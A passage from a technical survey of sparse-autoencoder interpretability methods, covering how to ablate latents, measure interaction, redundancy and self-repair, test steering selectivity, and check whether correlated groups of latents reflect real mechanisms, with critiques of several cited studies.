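An SAE does not reconstruct an activation a exactly. It leaves an error e, so that a = â + e. If an analyst gives the network the reconstruction with one latent missing, the network loses e as well. Kendiukhov avoids this in four steps:

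1. Run the network normally and record a at the chosen layer.
2. Encode a, then set the latent's activation f_i to zero.
3. Decode the original latents and the edited ones, and subtract the first result from the second.
4. Add this difference to a and run the remaining layers.

Because the decoder is linear, the difference is −f_i·d_i, where d_i is the latent's decoder direction. For a set S of latents and any replacement values r_i, the new activation is

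a′ = a + Σ_{i∈S} (r_i − f_i)·d_i.

Kendiukhov's companion paper, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), instead replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction. That can distort comparisons between single and joint ablations. Suppose losing e lowers the output by 1, and removing either of two latents lowers it by a further 0.2. Compared with the untouched network, each single ablation lowers the output by 1.2 and the joint ablation lowers it by 1.4, far less than the sum of 2.4. The latents seem to overlap heavily, although their effects add. Comparing with a run on the full reconstruction corrects the arithmetic, but the activation still lacks e.

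If the latents are in different layers, the analyst should encode the later layer again after removing the earlier latent. The removal may already have weakened the later latent, and subtracting its original contribution would then remove too much.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero ablation is less drastic for a latent than for an attention head, because most latents are already at zero on most tokens. The effect of mean ablation depends on the text used to compute the mean. A latent that fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens has a mean of 0.1, so with general text, mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. With prompts chosen because the latent fires on them, the mean could be close to 10, and mean ablation would change almost nothing. Resample ablation replaces the latent's value with its value on another input, called the donor.

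Correlation also complicates replacing several features at once. In the three-feature example with all three features on, F = 0.5. Each feature is on in half of natural inputs, so its mean is 0.5. The table shows the change in F, and the last two columns are averaged over donors.

| Features replaced | Zero | Mean | Resample, one donor | Resample, separate donors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
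| A1 and A2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| B | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |

Mean ablation sets the features to 0.5, a value that no natural input has. If resampling instead takes both values from one donor, A1 and A2 are both off half the time. With separate donors, both are off only a quarter of the time, and one often stays on and compensates for the other. An analyst should therefore take all of a group's values from the same donor to avoid underestimating the joint effect.

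### Interaction and the redundancy ratio

Let Δ_S be the change in output when the analyst removes the set S. For two features, the interaction compares the joint effect with the sum of the single effects:

I = Δ_12 − (Δ_1 + Δ_2).

The redundancy ratio divides them instead:

R = Δ_12 / (Δ_1 + Δ_2).

With zero ablation, removing A1 or A2 alone doesn't change F, but removing both lowers it by 2. Their interaction is −2, and the ratio is undefined because the single effects add up to 0. Removing B raises F by 1.5 whether or not A1 is also removed, so A1 and B have an interaction of 0 and a ratio of 1.

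The name "redundancy ratio" suggests that a low value means redundancy. For removals, the reverse is true, as three simple circuits show:

| Output | Remove one | Remove both | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·max(A1, A2): either is enough | 0 | −2 | −2 | Undefined |
| A1 + A2: effects add | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2·min(A1, A2): both necessary | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0.5 |

The ratio is above 1 when two features partly compensate for each other, because removing either one alone does less than its share of the damage. It is below 1 when each removal alone does more than its share.

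The interaction is easier to use than the ratio because it is the same whether the analyst removes features or adds them. Starting with A1 and A2 off and adding them also gives −2, which is the synergy score of Chen and colleagues. The ratio for those additions is 2/4 = 0.5. So a ratio of 0.5 indicates redundancy when adding features and mutual dependence when removing them.

### Fifteen name latents in GPT-2

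Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small shows that a joint ablation can easily look like evidence of backup. He trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9, at the last token of the name-completion prompts, such as those ending "Tom gave a ball to". Each of the ten most selective latents fired mainly when one particular name was the right answer. Ablating one of these latents lowered the right name's logit (the model's raw score for the next token) relative to the wrong name's by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the right answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts.

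He then ablated the most selective latents together:

| Latents ablated | Average preference for the right name | Correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways for the task, but the result does not show that the fifteen latents compensate for one another. The prompts used 16 names, and each prompt has only one right answer, so most of the ablated latents probably contributed little on any given prompt. If ablating each of ten latents causes a drop of 0.67 on a sixteenth of the prompts, the average should fall by about 0.42. It fell by 0.39, so the effects of those ten are roughly additive.

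Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here. The model starts with an average margin of 3.71, and losing 0.67 of it rarely changes which name comes first, so the 98% figure alone doesn't show that the latents have a consistent effect.

The size of that effect depended on the wording of the prompt, and a latent can keep detecting a name while the model relies on it much less. When Munigety changed the sentence to the form "it was Tom who handed a ball to", the latents kept firing almost as strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell to 0.42, from 0.89 on a second set of ordinary prompts. For the name Sid, it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

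### Pairs and triplets in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, also by Kendiukhov, tested small groups more systematically in Geneformer, the model of gene activity. He chose eight triplets of latents. In seven of them, all three latents came from the same biological pathway, such as vesicle transport. For each triplet, he ablated all seven combinations (three singles, three pairs and all three together) in 200 cells and measured how latents in the last layer changed.

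The effect size was Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation, and the ratio for a triplet was

R_ABC = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

The ratio averaged 0.59 for the same-pathway triplets. The paper cites a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs from a companion study. One version of that study lists joint ablation as untested, but pairs within the new triplets gave a similar average of 0.75. Of 5,000 joint effects measured on target latents, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the single effects and seven were larger. Kendiukhov interprets these results as showing that redundancy increases as more latents are involved, and that no logic gates need several latents at once.

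The ratios do not support that reading. A circuit that needs both latents gives a removal ratio of 0.5, as the min circuit above shows, and true backups give a ratio above 1. Each of Kendiukhov's triplets had one latent from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If an earlier latent acts mainly through a later one, removing either breaks the same chain and removing both adds little, which would lower the ratio without any duplication.

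A more basic problem is that the effect size d may not add even when the underlying effects do. The tracing procedure in the companion study keeps a running mean and variance of the changes, which suggests that d is the average change divided by the spread of the changes. Doubling every change would then leave d the same, since the spread would double too. If two ablations have additive effects that vary independently from cell to cell with equal spread, then when both are applied, the average changes add but the spread grows by a factor of √2. The ratio of the combined d to the sum of the separate d's is therefore 1/√2. For three such ablations, it is 1/√3.

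| Latents ablated together | Reported ratio | Ratio for additive, independent effects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 same-pathway pairs (median) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Pairs within same-pathway triplets | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Seven same-pathway triplets | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One triplet across two pathways | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Latents with no interaction would produce almost exactly the reported numbers. If the standard deviation instead describes the spread of the activations, as "pooled" in the companion study could mean, this objection fails but the other two remain. Dividing average changes without standardising them would settle the question.

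Even with that correction, the ratios would be weak evidence about how common redundancy is in language models. Geneformer's inputs are lists of genes ranked by activity, the triplets came from a few well-described pathways, and all the cells belonged to one laboratory cell line. But ablating every combination within a small group, on the same inputs, is also the right way to test a handful of latents in a language model.

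### Self-repair

A single ablation can also have a small effect because later components respond to it and offset part of the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. In 2024, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured it for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving out anything that later components do with that output. Then

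self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect. In those cases, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

One cause is LayerNorm, a step that divides the activation vector by a measure of its size before the network produces its output. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the division amplifies whatever is left. If the correct token's logit is 15, an amplification of 2% adds 0.3. By a rough estimate, this amplification offset about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation triggered it most reliably. For one head in Pythia-160M, it occurred on every token examined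 under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resampling.

A second cause is that some later neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they have less to cancel when the head is ablated. These neurons differed between prompts, and the paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

#### Graded ablation

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that it does have one. In their account, the compensating components counteract the signal all along, in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on after the damage, and ablation only removes signal for them to counteract.

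Their main evidence comes from their experiment on true and false statements, in which they changed the signal by graded amounts. Each true statement had a false partner with the same wording apart from one fact. If a neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. They found that the contribution of a downstream component r to the model's verdict followed a straight line,

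E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ,

where own_r doesn't depend on the dose and γ_r is negative for a counterweight.

The lines were fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a component's range of response. A component that stayed idle until the signal was nearly lost would have shown a flat response and then a jump. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the law holds only for activations between the two natural values.

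On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This result challenges the older account of backup heads but does not rule it out, because the other three heads did not follow the law and most of the evidence comes from one true-or-false task.

The distinction affects how to interpret a pair of ablations. Suppose an upstream feature P contributes 1 to the output. In one network, a counterweight N always subtracts 0.7 times P. In another, N is a backup that contributes nothing while P is at half strength or more, and contributes 0.7 when P is removed.

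| Change to the network | N is a counterweight | N is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove N | +0.7 | 0 |
| Remove both | −0.3 | −1 |
| Interaction | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Halve P | −0.15 | −0.5 |

Removing P has the same effect in both networks, and the interaction is also the same. If N is a counterweight, the drop of 0.3 is P's real net effect, and P and N have opposite functions. If N is a backup, the drop understates how much the output depends on the function they share. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by removing N alone or by weakening P in steps.

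#### The dose hidden in an ordinary ablation

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses ablation because it has no strength to tune. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, ablation does have a strength, but it is set by the data. If a neuron is at 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of −2, well past the value for a false statement. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the existing signal, so an average over both would mix two opposite interventions.

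On average, mean ablation gives a value near the pair's midpoint, but this doesn't hold for every pair, and the dose can be very large for pairs with little contrast. Doses are often more consistent for latents, because zeroing a latent that is active on one prompt and inactive on its partner gives a dose of exactly −1.

### An order for the tests

An analyst with a candidate group can work through four kinds of ablation, comparing each with matched random controls.

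1. **Single.** Ablate each feature alone. The controls are single latents from the same layer that fire about as often and as strongly on these prompts.
2. **Leave-one-out.** Ablate every member except one. If the output survives, the remaining member is enough without the others. The controls are random sets of the same reduced size.
3. **Pairwise.** Ablate two members at a time and calculate the interaction. Random pairs should fire together about as often as the real ones. They are necessary because LayerNorm and other nonlinear steps can produce an interaction between unrelated latents.
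4. **Whole group.** Ablate all the members and compare the effect with that of random groups of the same size, layers and activity.

The whole-group test is worth running even if single, pairwise and leave-one-out ablations have no effect. If a group consists of three exact copies of a feature, and any one copy is enough to maintain the output, those ablations all change the output by 0, and only removing all three copies shows that the output depends on them.

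Controls should also match how far the ablation moves the activation. Ablating two latents of strength 3 moves it by 4.2 if their decoder directions are at right angles, and by 5.7 if the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Correlated groups often contain aligned latents, so ablating a random group with the same activity may move the activation much less.

#### Cost

Testing a group of 20 latents requires 20 single ablations, 20 leave-one-out ablations and 190 pair ablations. With 200 active latents there are 19,900 pairs, and each has to be run on many prompts. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 latents one at a time in 20 cells each, which took 17.7 hours on a laptop. He estimated that it would have taken about 20 days if he had not saved the results of the unablated runs. At the same speed, ablating all 8.3 million pairs of those latents would take about four years.

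Pairwise tests are therefore practical only within a shortlist, which can be chosen using gradients or co-activation. Gradients may miss redundant features, so the shortlist should include the close correlates of any latent that ranks highly. The number of leave-one-out tests grows only linearly with the size of the group, and their results can show which members are worth testing in pairs.

#### Activations outside their usual range

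Ablating features together removes more of the activation vector than ablating one, and may put the network in a state that no text would produce. A large drop in performance could then come from general damage rather than the loss of these features. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* recommends avoiding zero ablation or holding LayerNorm's scaling factor at its original value. The analyst can also compare the length of the ablated activations with that of natural ones, measure the distance between them, and check whether predictions on unrelated tasks get worse. It also helps to weaken the whole group in steps, since an effect that appears only at the last step may come from activations leaving their usual range.

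When features nearly always fire together, ablating only one of them may take the network further from its natural states than ablating them all. In the three-feature example, switching off A1 alone creates a state that never occurs naturally, while switching off all three creates one that occurs half the time.

#### Repeating the ablation in another dictionary

A latent's effect may also depend on how one training run happened to divide a concept. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* describes a test for this. The analyst trains two SAEs on the same layer with different random seeds, pairs each latent with its closest counterpart, ablates both, and measures the difference between their effects relative to the first effect. A second effect in the same direction but half as large has an error of 0.25, which just passes the test.

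One-to-one matching fails if the second SAE has split the concept across several latents. The paper therefore also tests replacements that combine several latents, including one that uses ridge regression to rebuild the first latent's contribution from all the latents in the second SAE. If only a combination reproduces the effect, its members are candidates for joint ablation in the second SAE, even if each has little effect alone.

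## How a group can hide causally distinct mechanisms

Grouping A1, A2 and B from the three-feature example by correlation makes them look like one minor contributor to F, because A1 and A2 together add 2 and B subtracts 1.5, leaving a net effect of only 0.5. On text from a new source, F is −1.5 if only B is active and 2 if only A1 and A2 are active. A label such as "weakly supports F" fits neither value and has the wrong sign for the first.

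Dividing the net effect by the total size of the separate effects shows how much cancels out. Here the result is 0.5/(2 + 1.5) = 0.14, whereas a group whose parts all change the output in the same direction scores 1. A1 and A2 have to count as one part, because ablating either alone does nothing. Effects can cancel more in larger groups. If 100 features each change the output by 0.1 in random directions, their separate effects total 10, but the net effect is typically only about 1.

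A large joint effect doesn't rule out separate mechanisms either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine latents together sharply lowered accuracy, which could happen whether the latents all do one job or each does a different step of the task.

### How features with different jobs end up in one group

Features that respond to the same words can push the output in opposite directions. Arora and colleagues often saw this in attribution graphs, so their clustering method gives such pairs a similarity of zero. Patel and colleagues instruct the language model that forms their groups to separate latents that represent a concept, latents that make the model say the word for it, and latents that suppress that word. All three kinds might have "Austin" in their descriptions and fire on the same prompt. Frequent joint firing doesn't rule out opposite effects, because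 the bound in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* limits the magnitude of two latents' causal similarity but not its sign.

Two features can also activate on the same input but affect different outputs, without opposing each other. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a latent that looks like a detector for the word "is". Its behaviour across prompts shows that it promotes "capital" as the next word. Grouping it with other latents that fire on "is" would hide this role.

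Such mismatches seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that describes what activates a latent, which tokens the latent promotes when amplified, and how the two are related. One latent fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Among the latents whose trigger and output the agent could both describe reliably, 70.7% had a trigger and an output with different meanings. That percentage depends on how strictly one defines "different", since cats and cuteness are somewhat related. It also describes single latents rather than pairs, but if a latent's trigger so often doesn't determine its output, two latents with the same trigger can easily have different outputs.

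*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few latents scored high on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. A group chosen by what activates its members may therefore contain many latents that are of little use for steering.

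Sometimes two features fire together because the same text triggers both. A harmful request normally leads a chat model to recognize the harm and to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found these two signals at different tokens. At the last token of the request, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the last template token after it, they cluster by whether the model refuses. Without those template tokens, Llama3-Instruct-8B refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96.0%.

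Steering along the harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse, so the two directions might look the same to an analyst who measured only refusals. But in the paper's specially designed "reply inversion" task, steering along the two directions produced opposite behaviour. Merging them into one "harmful request" group would hide the important case in which a model represents a request as harmful but complies anyway.

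Finally, a correlation may hold in only one corpus. Jiang and colleagues, for example, traced a correlation between question and software latents to StackExchange-style discussions. A group based on it would be misleading for questions about cooking, where only the question latents would fire.

### Mueller and colleagues' four-concept test

Mueller and colleagues deliberately created correlations of this kind in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They set the correlation between two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, by oversampling sentences that had both. They changed only the training data for the probes and SAEs, and kept the language models, Pythia-70M and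 Gemma-2-2B, fixed.

They compared logistic-regression probes with four kinds of SAE:

- ReLU SAEs, the basic design.
- Top-K SAEs, which keep only the largest activations.
- SpADE SAEs, which make weaker assumptions about how the model arranges concepts.
- SSAEs, which learn from the differences between the activations of paired sentences.

They also included published SAEs trained on ordinary text. For each value of each concept, they found the feature whose activation correlated best with the label, then averaged these correlations.

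Probes scored highest until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Scores for both the probes and the SpADE SAEs held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5, then fell. Two labels that are each present half the time disagree on 25% of examples at a correlation of 0.5 and on 5% at 0.9. Scores for the SSAEs held steady up to a correlation of 1, as expected from the theory behind them. The published SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, so a large and varied corpus may partly make up for the lack of concept-specific data.

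Most SAE latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. When a probe was restricted to a few latents, its accuracy generally stopped improving at about ten. An analyst could easily group those ten and label the group with the concept, since every correlational measure links its members to that concept alone.

#### Side effects of steering

Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a latent would change its own concept and little else. For each concept value they took the single best-correlated latent, set it to five times its highest activation, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept. Their selectivity score is

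selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. That sum covers several values of three other concepts, and a shift from present to past tense can count under both tenses, so the average side effect is smaller than the intended effect. Still, steering regularly changed concepts that seemed unrelated to the latent, judging by its activations. Averages also hide variation between concepts, and in most settings at least one concept had a much more selective latent than the rest.

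Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, and one of those drops was 0.01. The correlations that Mueller and colleagues added to the SAE training data are therefore probably not the main cause of the side effects. The language model may itself link these concepts downstream, because it learned from text in which they are correlated. Strong steering may also contribute. Guo and colleagues found that gradients no longer predicted the effects of steering at five times a latent's highest activation well, so some side effects may be general disruption.

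#### Features that do not interact can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. If the two match, they call the latents disjoint. It is easy to confuse this property with selectivity, as two invented cases show:

| Steered | Case 1: sentiment | Case 1: tense | Case 2: sentiment | Case 2: tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
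| Latent p | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Latent q | +1 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Both | +3 | +5 | +0.5 | +3 |

In the first case, the latents do not interact, since their joint effects are exact sums of their individual effects, but each latent changes both concepts. In the second, each latent changes only one concept when steered alone, but q interferes with p when both are active. In the three-feature example, as in the first case, A1 and B do not interact, although both change F.

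The real latents resembled the first case. The sum of the separate effects explained 98% to 100% of the variation in the joint effects, even when the SAE's training data had a correlation of 0.9. This measure may somewhat overstate how additive the effects are, because the researchers used steering strengths from 0.1 to 5. If they pooled these strengths, the difference between weak and strong steering would account for much of the variation and could hide a modest interaction. Values this high would still be unlikely if strong interactions were common.

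If side effects simply add, those with opposite signs cancel when an analyst steers several latents together. For example, ten sentiment latents might each also disturb tense, half towards the past and half towards the present, and the group would still look selective for sentiment. The side effects would return if the analyst later steered or ablated only part of the group. Mueller and colleagues steered one latent per concept, so they did not test for this cancellation.

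The experiments used simple generated sentences with only four concepts, all categories. The results therefore show that clean activations can come with messy effects, but not how often this happens on ordinary text. The experiments also used latents selected by their correlation with the input, a method that tends to favour what Arad and colleagues call input features.

### What a latent represents and what it does

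Even a single latent can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this variation in three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, July 2026). They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logit of every possible next token changed.

One study distinguishes value-like latents, which carry stable information such as the country a city is in, from pointer-like latents, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. It identified value-like latents by finding which ones had to be swapped to change a city's country in the model's answer. For pointer-like latents, it looked for those active on at least 90% of prompts in tasks such as copying random sequences or applying made-up rules.

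If v_i is the direction of the logit change in context i, the average similarity over all pairs of contexts is

C = average of cos(v_i, v_k) for i ≠ k.

C is 1 if removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction, but a low value can have several causes. For example, if the effect points one way in four contexts and exactly the opposite way in four others, C is −0.14, close to the 0 expected for unrelated effects. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test whether the effects lie along one line, form several clusters, or stay within a few dimensions.

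| Latents | Enough data to classify | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
| Value-like, Top-K | 1,167 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 |

The last row counts a latent once for each task in which it qualified. Between 14% and 36% of the value-like latents had effects with some simpler structure, usually spanning several dimensions. Of the 239 pointer-like cases, 159 fit none of the categories, and another 74 had diffuse or high-dimensional effects.

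These varied effects do not show that each latent contains several mechanisms. A latent that helps to copy words has the same function in every prompt, but it must promote "apple" in one and "car" in another. The categories also depend on chosen cut-offs, and the effects of a latent that fits no category are unexplained but not necessarily random.

This finding means that a label describing a group's effect on the output for one prompt may be wrong for the next. It also means that two copying latents can have matching effects on every prompt even though neither has a stable effect across prompts. Averaging each latent's effects across prompts before comparing them would obscure this match, so it is better to compare latents within each prompt and then average the similarities, as the clustering method of Arora and colleagues does.

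### When different circuits implement one mechanism

An analyst may also make the opposite error and treat every structural difference as a separate mechanism. Suppose one analysis of the three-feature example keeps A1 and B, and another keeps A2 and B. The two circuits share one of three features, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, but give the same output on every natural input.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated random sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes connections between attention heads and MLP layers when doing so barely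 changes the output. Three samples for each condition and model gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366 on average. But two circuits from different samples of the same band overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the difference came from the extraction process.

The circuits also worked on one another's inputs. In the largest model, they were right 88% of the time on their own condition and 86% on the others. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the core of connections common to all five conditions was less accurate than the full circuits, but including every connection found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. When the researchers transplanted an activation from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another, these models gave the answer that matched the transplanted activation at least 94% of the time.

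Makou and colleagues also report a result that is harder to interpret: adding the connections specific to one band helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. In every model, the gain on the connections' own band equals, to two decimal places, the whole gap between the common core and the full circuit. Either the band's own connections can replace all the shared ones outside the core, or the added sets also included those shared connections. In the second case, we would expect the gain to carry over to other bands.

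The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-token circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, so it is probably not a general effect of token frequency.

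As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, either copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated extractions of the same rule's circuit, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, which makes the overall conclusion more convincing.

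Makou and colleagues did not test features inside a component, and they leave open whether circuits of SAE latents behave the same way. Such circuits probably often do, because SAE dictionaries contain many near-duplicate latents. If so, low overlap between two groups of latents is weak evidence that they are different mechanisms, just as high co-activation within a group is weak evidence that it is a single mechanism.

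### The defence of coarse groups

Every explanation of a network leaves out some detail, so the differences a group hides are a problem only if they affect what the analyst wants to predict. Makou and colleagues relate this to causal emergence, the idea from Hoel and colleagues (2013) that a coarse description of a system can capture its causal interactions more effectively than a detailed one.

The three-feature example contains a good coarse description as well as a bad one. Let M be 1 when either A feature is on, and 0 otherwise. M and B together determine F in all eight possible states:

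| M | B | Number of detailed states | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Replacing A1 and A2 with M loses no information about F, because every combination of A features with the same M has the same effect. M also predicts that ablating A1 alone will have no effect while A2 is on, since M stays at 1. A single on-off variable for all three features is accurate only when they are all on or all off. This is true of every natural input in the example, so the larger group is enough to predict F as long as the inputs don't change and nobody intervenes.

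In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt reproduced basic SAE steering on Llama 3.1, but found that it depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. They also had trouble telling thematically similar latents apart. They conclude that research should focus less on interpreting internal representations and more on reliably predicting and controlling what a model writes. On this view, it may not matter which of five coffee latents is active if the group reliably predicts text about coffee.

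As with attribution scores, though, a group that is adequate for prediction may not be adequate for control. A monitor can use a mixed group as long as its members keep occurring together, but opposing effects hidden within the group matter once someone intervenes. Steering along the average direction of A1, A2 and B may change F very little, and a researcher may conclude that the features are unimportant, even though steering B alone would have had a large effect.

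Coarse evaluation can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. When Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections of the core common to all conditions, accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across models. When they kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, as many evaluations do, accuracy ranged from 51% to 99%. The second method is a legitimate way to test which components are enough for the task, but it credits the core with the effects of connections that are not part of the explanation.

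A coarse group is easiest to defend when the analyst states which inputs and interventions it should cover. Using a "coffee" group to predict the topic of ordinary web text requires only a modest claim about the group. If intervening on the same group is supposed to remove coffee from the model's writing without affecting tea, the claim also depends on the separate effects of the group's members.

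## Testing whether a group reflects real structure

Three kinds of test can show whether a group is a single unit. Stability tests check whether the group reappears when the data or the dictionary changes, geometric tests check whether its members' activations form one shape, and interventions check whether its members serve the same function. These are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger tests generally take more work. Stability tests are a useful filter, but a wrong group can pass them. In the three-feature example, {A1, A2} and {A1, A2, B} would both reappear in every sample of natural inputs.

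### Does the group return?

The test that takes the least compute is to keep the same dictionary and resample the text. The analyst draws random halves of the documents, repeats the grouping on each half, and counts how often each pair of members lands in the same group. Drawing whole documents is better than drawing single tokens, because tokens from one document resemble each other, and splitting them between halves would make the halves look too similar.

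The count needs a baseline. If the method puts three quarters of all latents into one large cluster, two random latents will both be in it with probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56, so a pair that stays together in 60% of the samples is hardly better than chance. Shuffling each latent's activations, as in the null runs for dependence edges, gives a second baseline, since any group that still forms is noise. A latent that is missing from the group in some samples may still belong to it, because near copies can replace one another in a group, as they do in sparse probes.

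Repeating the test on another corpus shows how widely the group holds, and would reveal a group that depends on the kind of text sampled, such as the question and software latents from programming forums.

#### Small changes of wording

Groups can also change with the wording of a single phrase. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, recorded which latents fired on a noun in sentences of the form "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". They expected most of the noun's latents to stay active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. In 200 such series, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and the share rose with each adjective.

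Latents were also lost in SAEs that don't fix the number of active latents, so the losses don't come only from new latents displacing old ones. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, since matryoshka SAEs, which reduce it, showed similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network. Most of these were close to zero on the noun, not strongly negative, so the information had probably faded or moved rather than been cancelled.

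Adding an adjective changes the noun's position and the word before it. A few of the lost latents may represent these rather than the shovel, so some of the loss may be legitimate. Swapping one adjective for another would help check this, because the noun's position would stay the same.

To test a group, the analyst checks whether its members become inactive together. If one becomes inactive while the others stay active, the correlation is weaker than it appeared on the original prompt. The interventions below need natural inputs like this one, where only some members are active.

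#### Another training seed

A group may also be specific to one SAE's training run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three random seeds. They called a latent stable if both other SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

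The share of latents that were stable was 64% with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. With 256 active, most latents rarely or never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. A group can therefore fail this test because of the SAE's settings, so it is worth trying a lower L0 (fewer active latents per token) before rejecting the group.

Matching by direction could pair the wrong latents, so Lim and colleagues also compared activations. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations near zero. Lim and colleagues also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match at 0.7. An analyst can use the same rotation to measure how often a whole group would reappear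 in the other dictionary by chance.

In the same study, latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to be stable, and closeness alone predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82. Members of a correlated group often have close neighbours, so they would tend to reappear more often than the average latent even if the grouping were wrong. The fair comparison is with latents that have equally close neighbours. All the SAEs saw the training text in the same order, which probably made them easier to match.

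#### When the members change but the group survives

The opposite can happen as well. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three latents in another have

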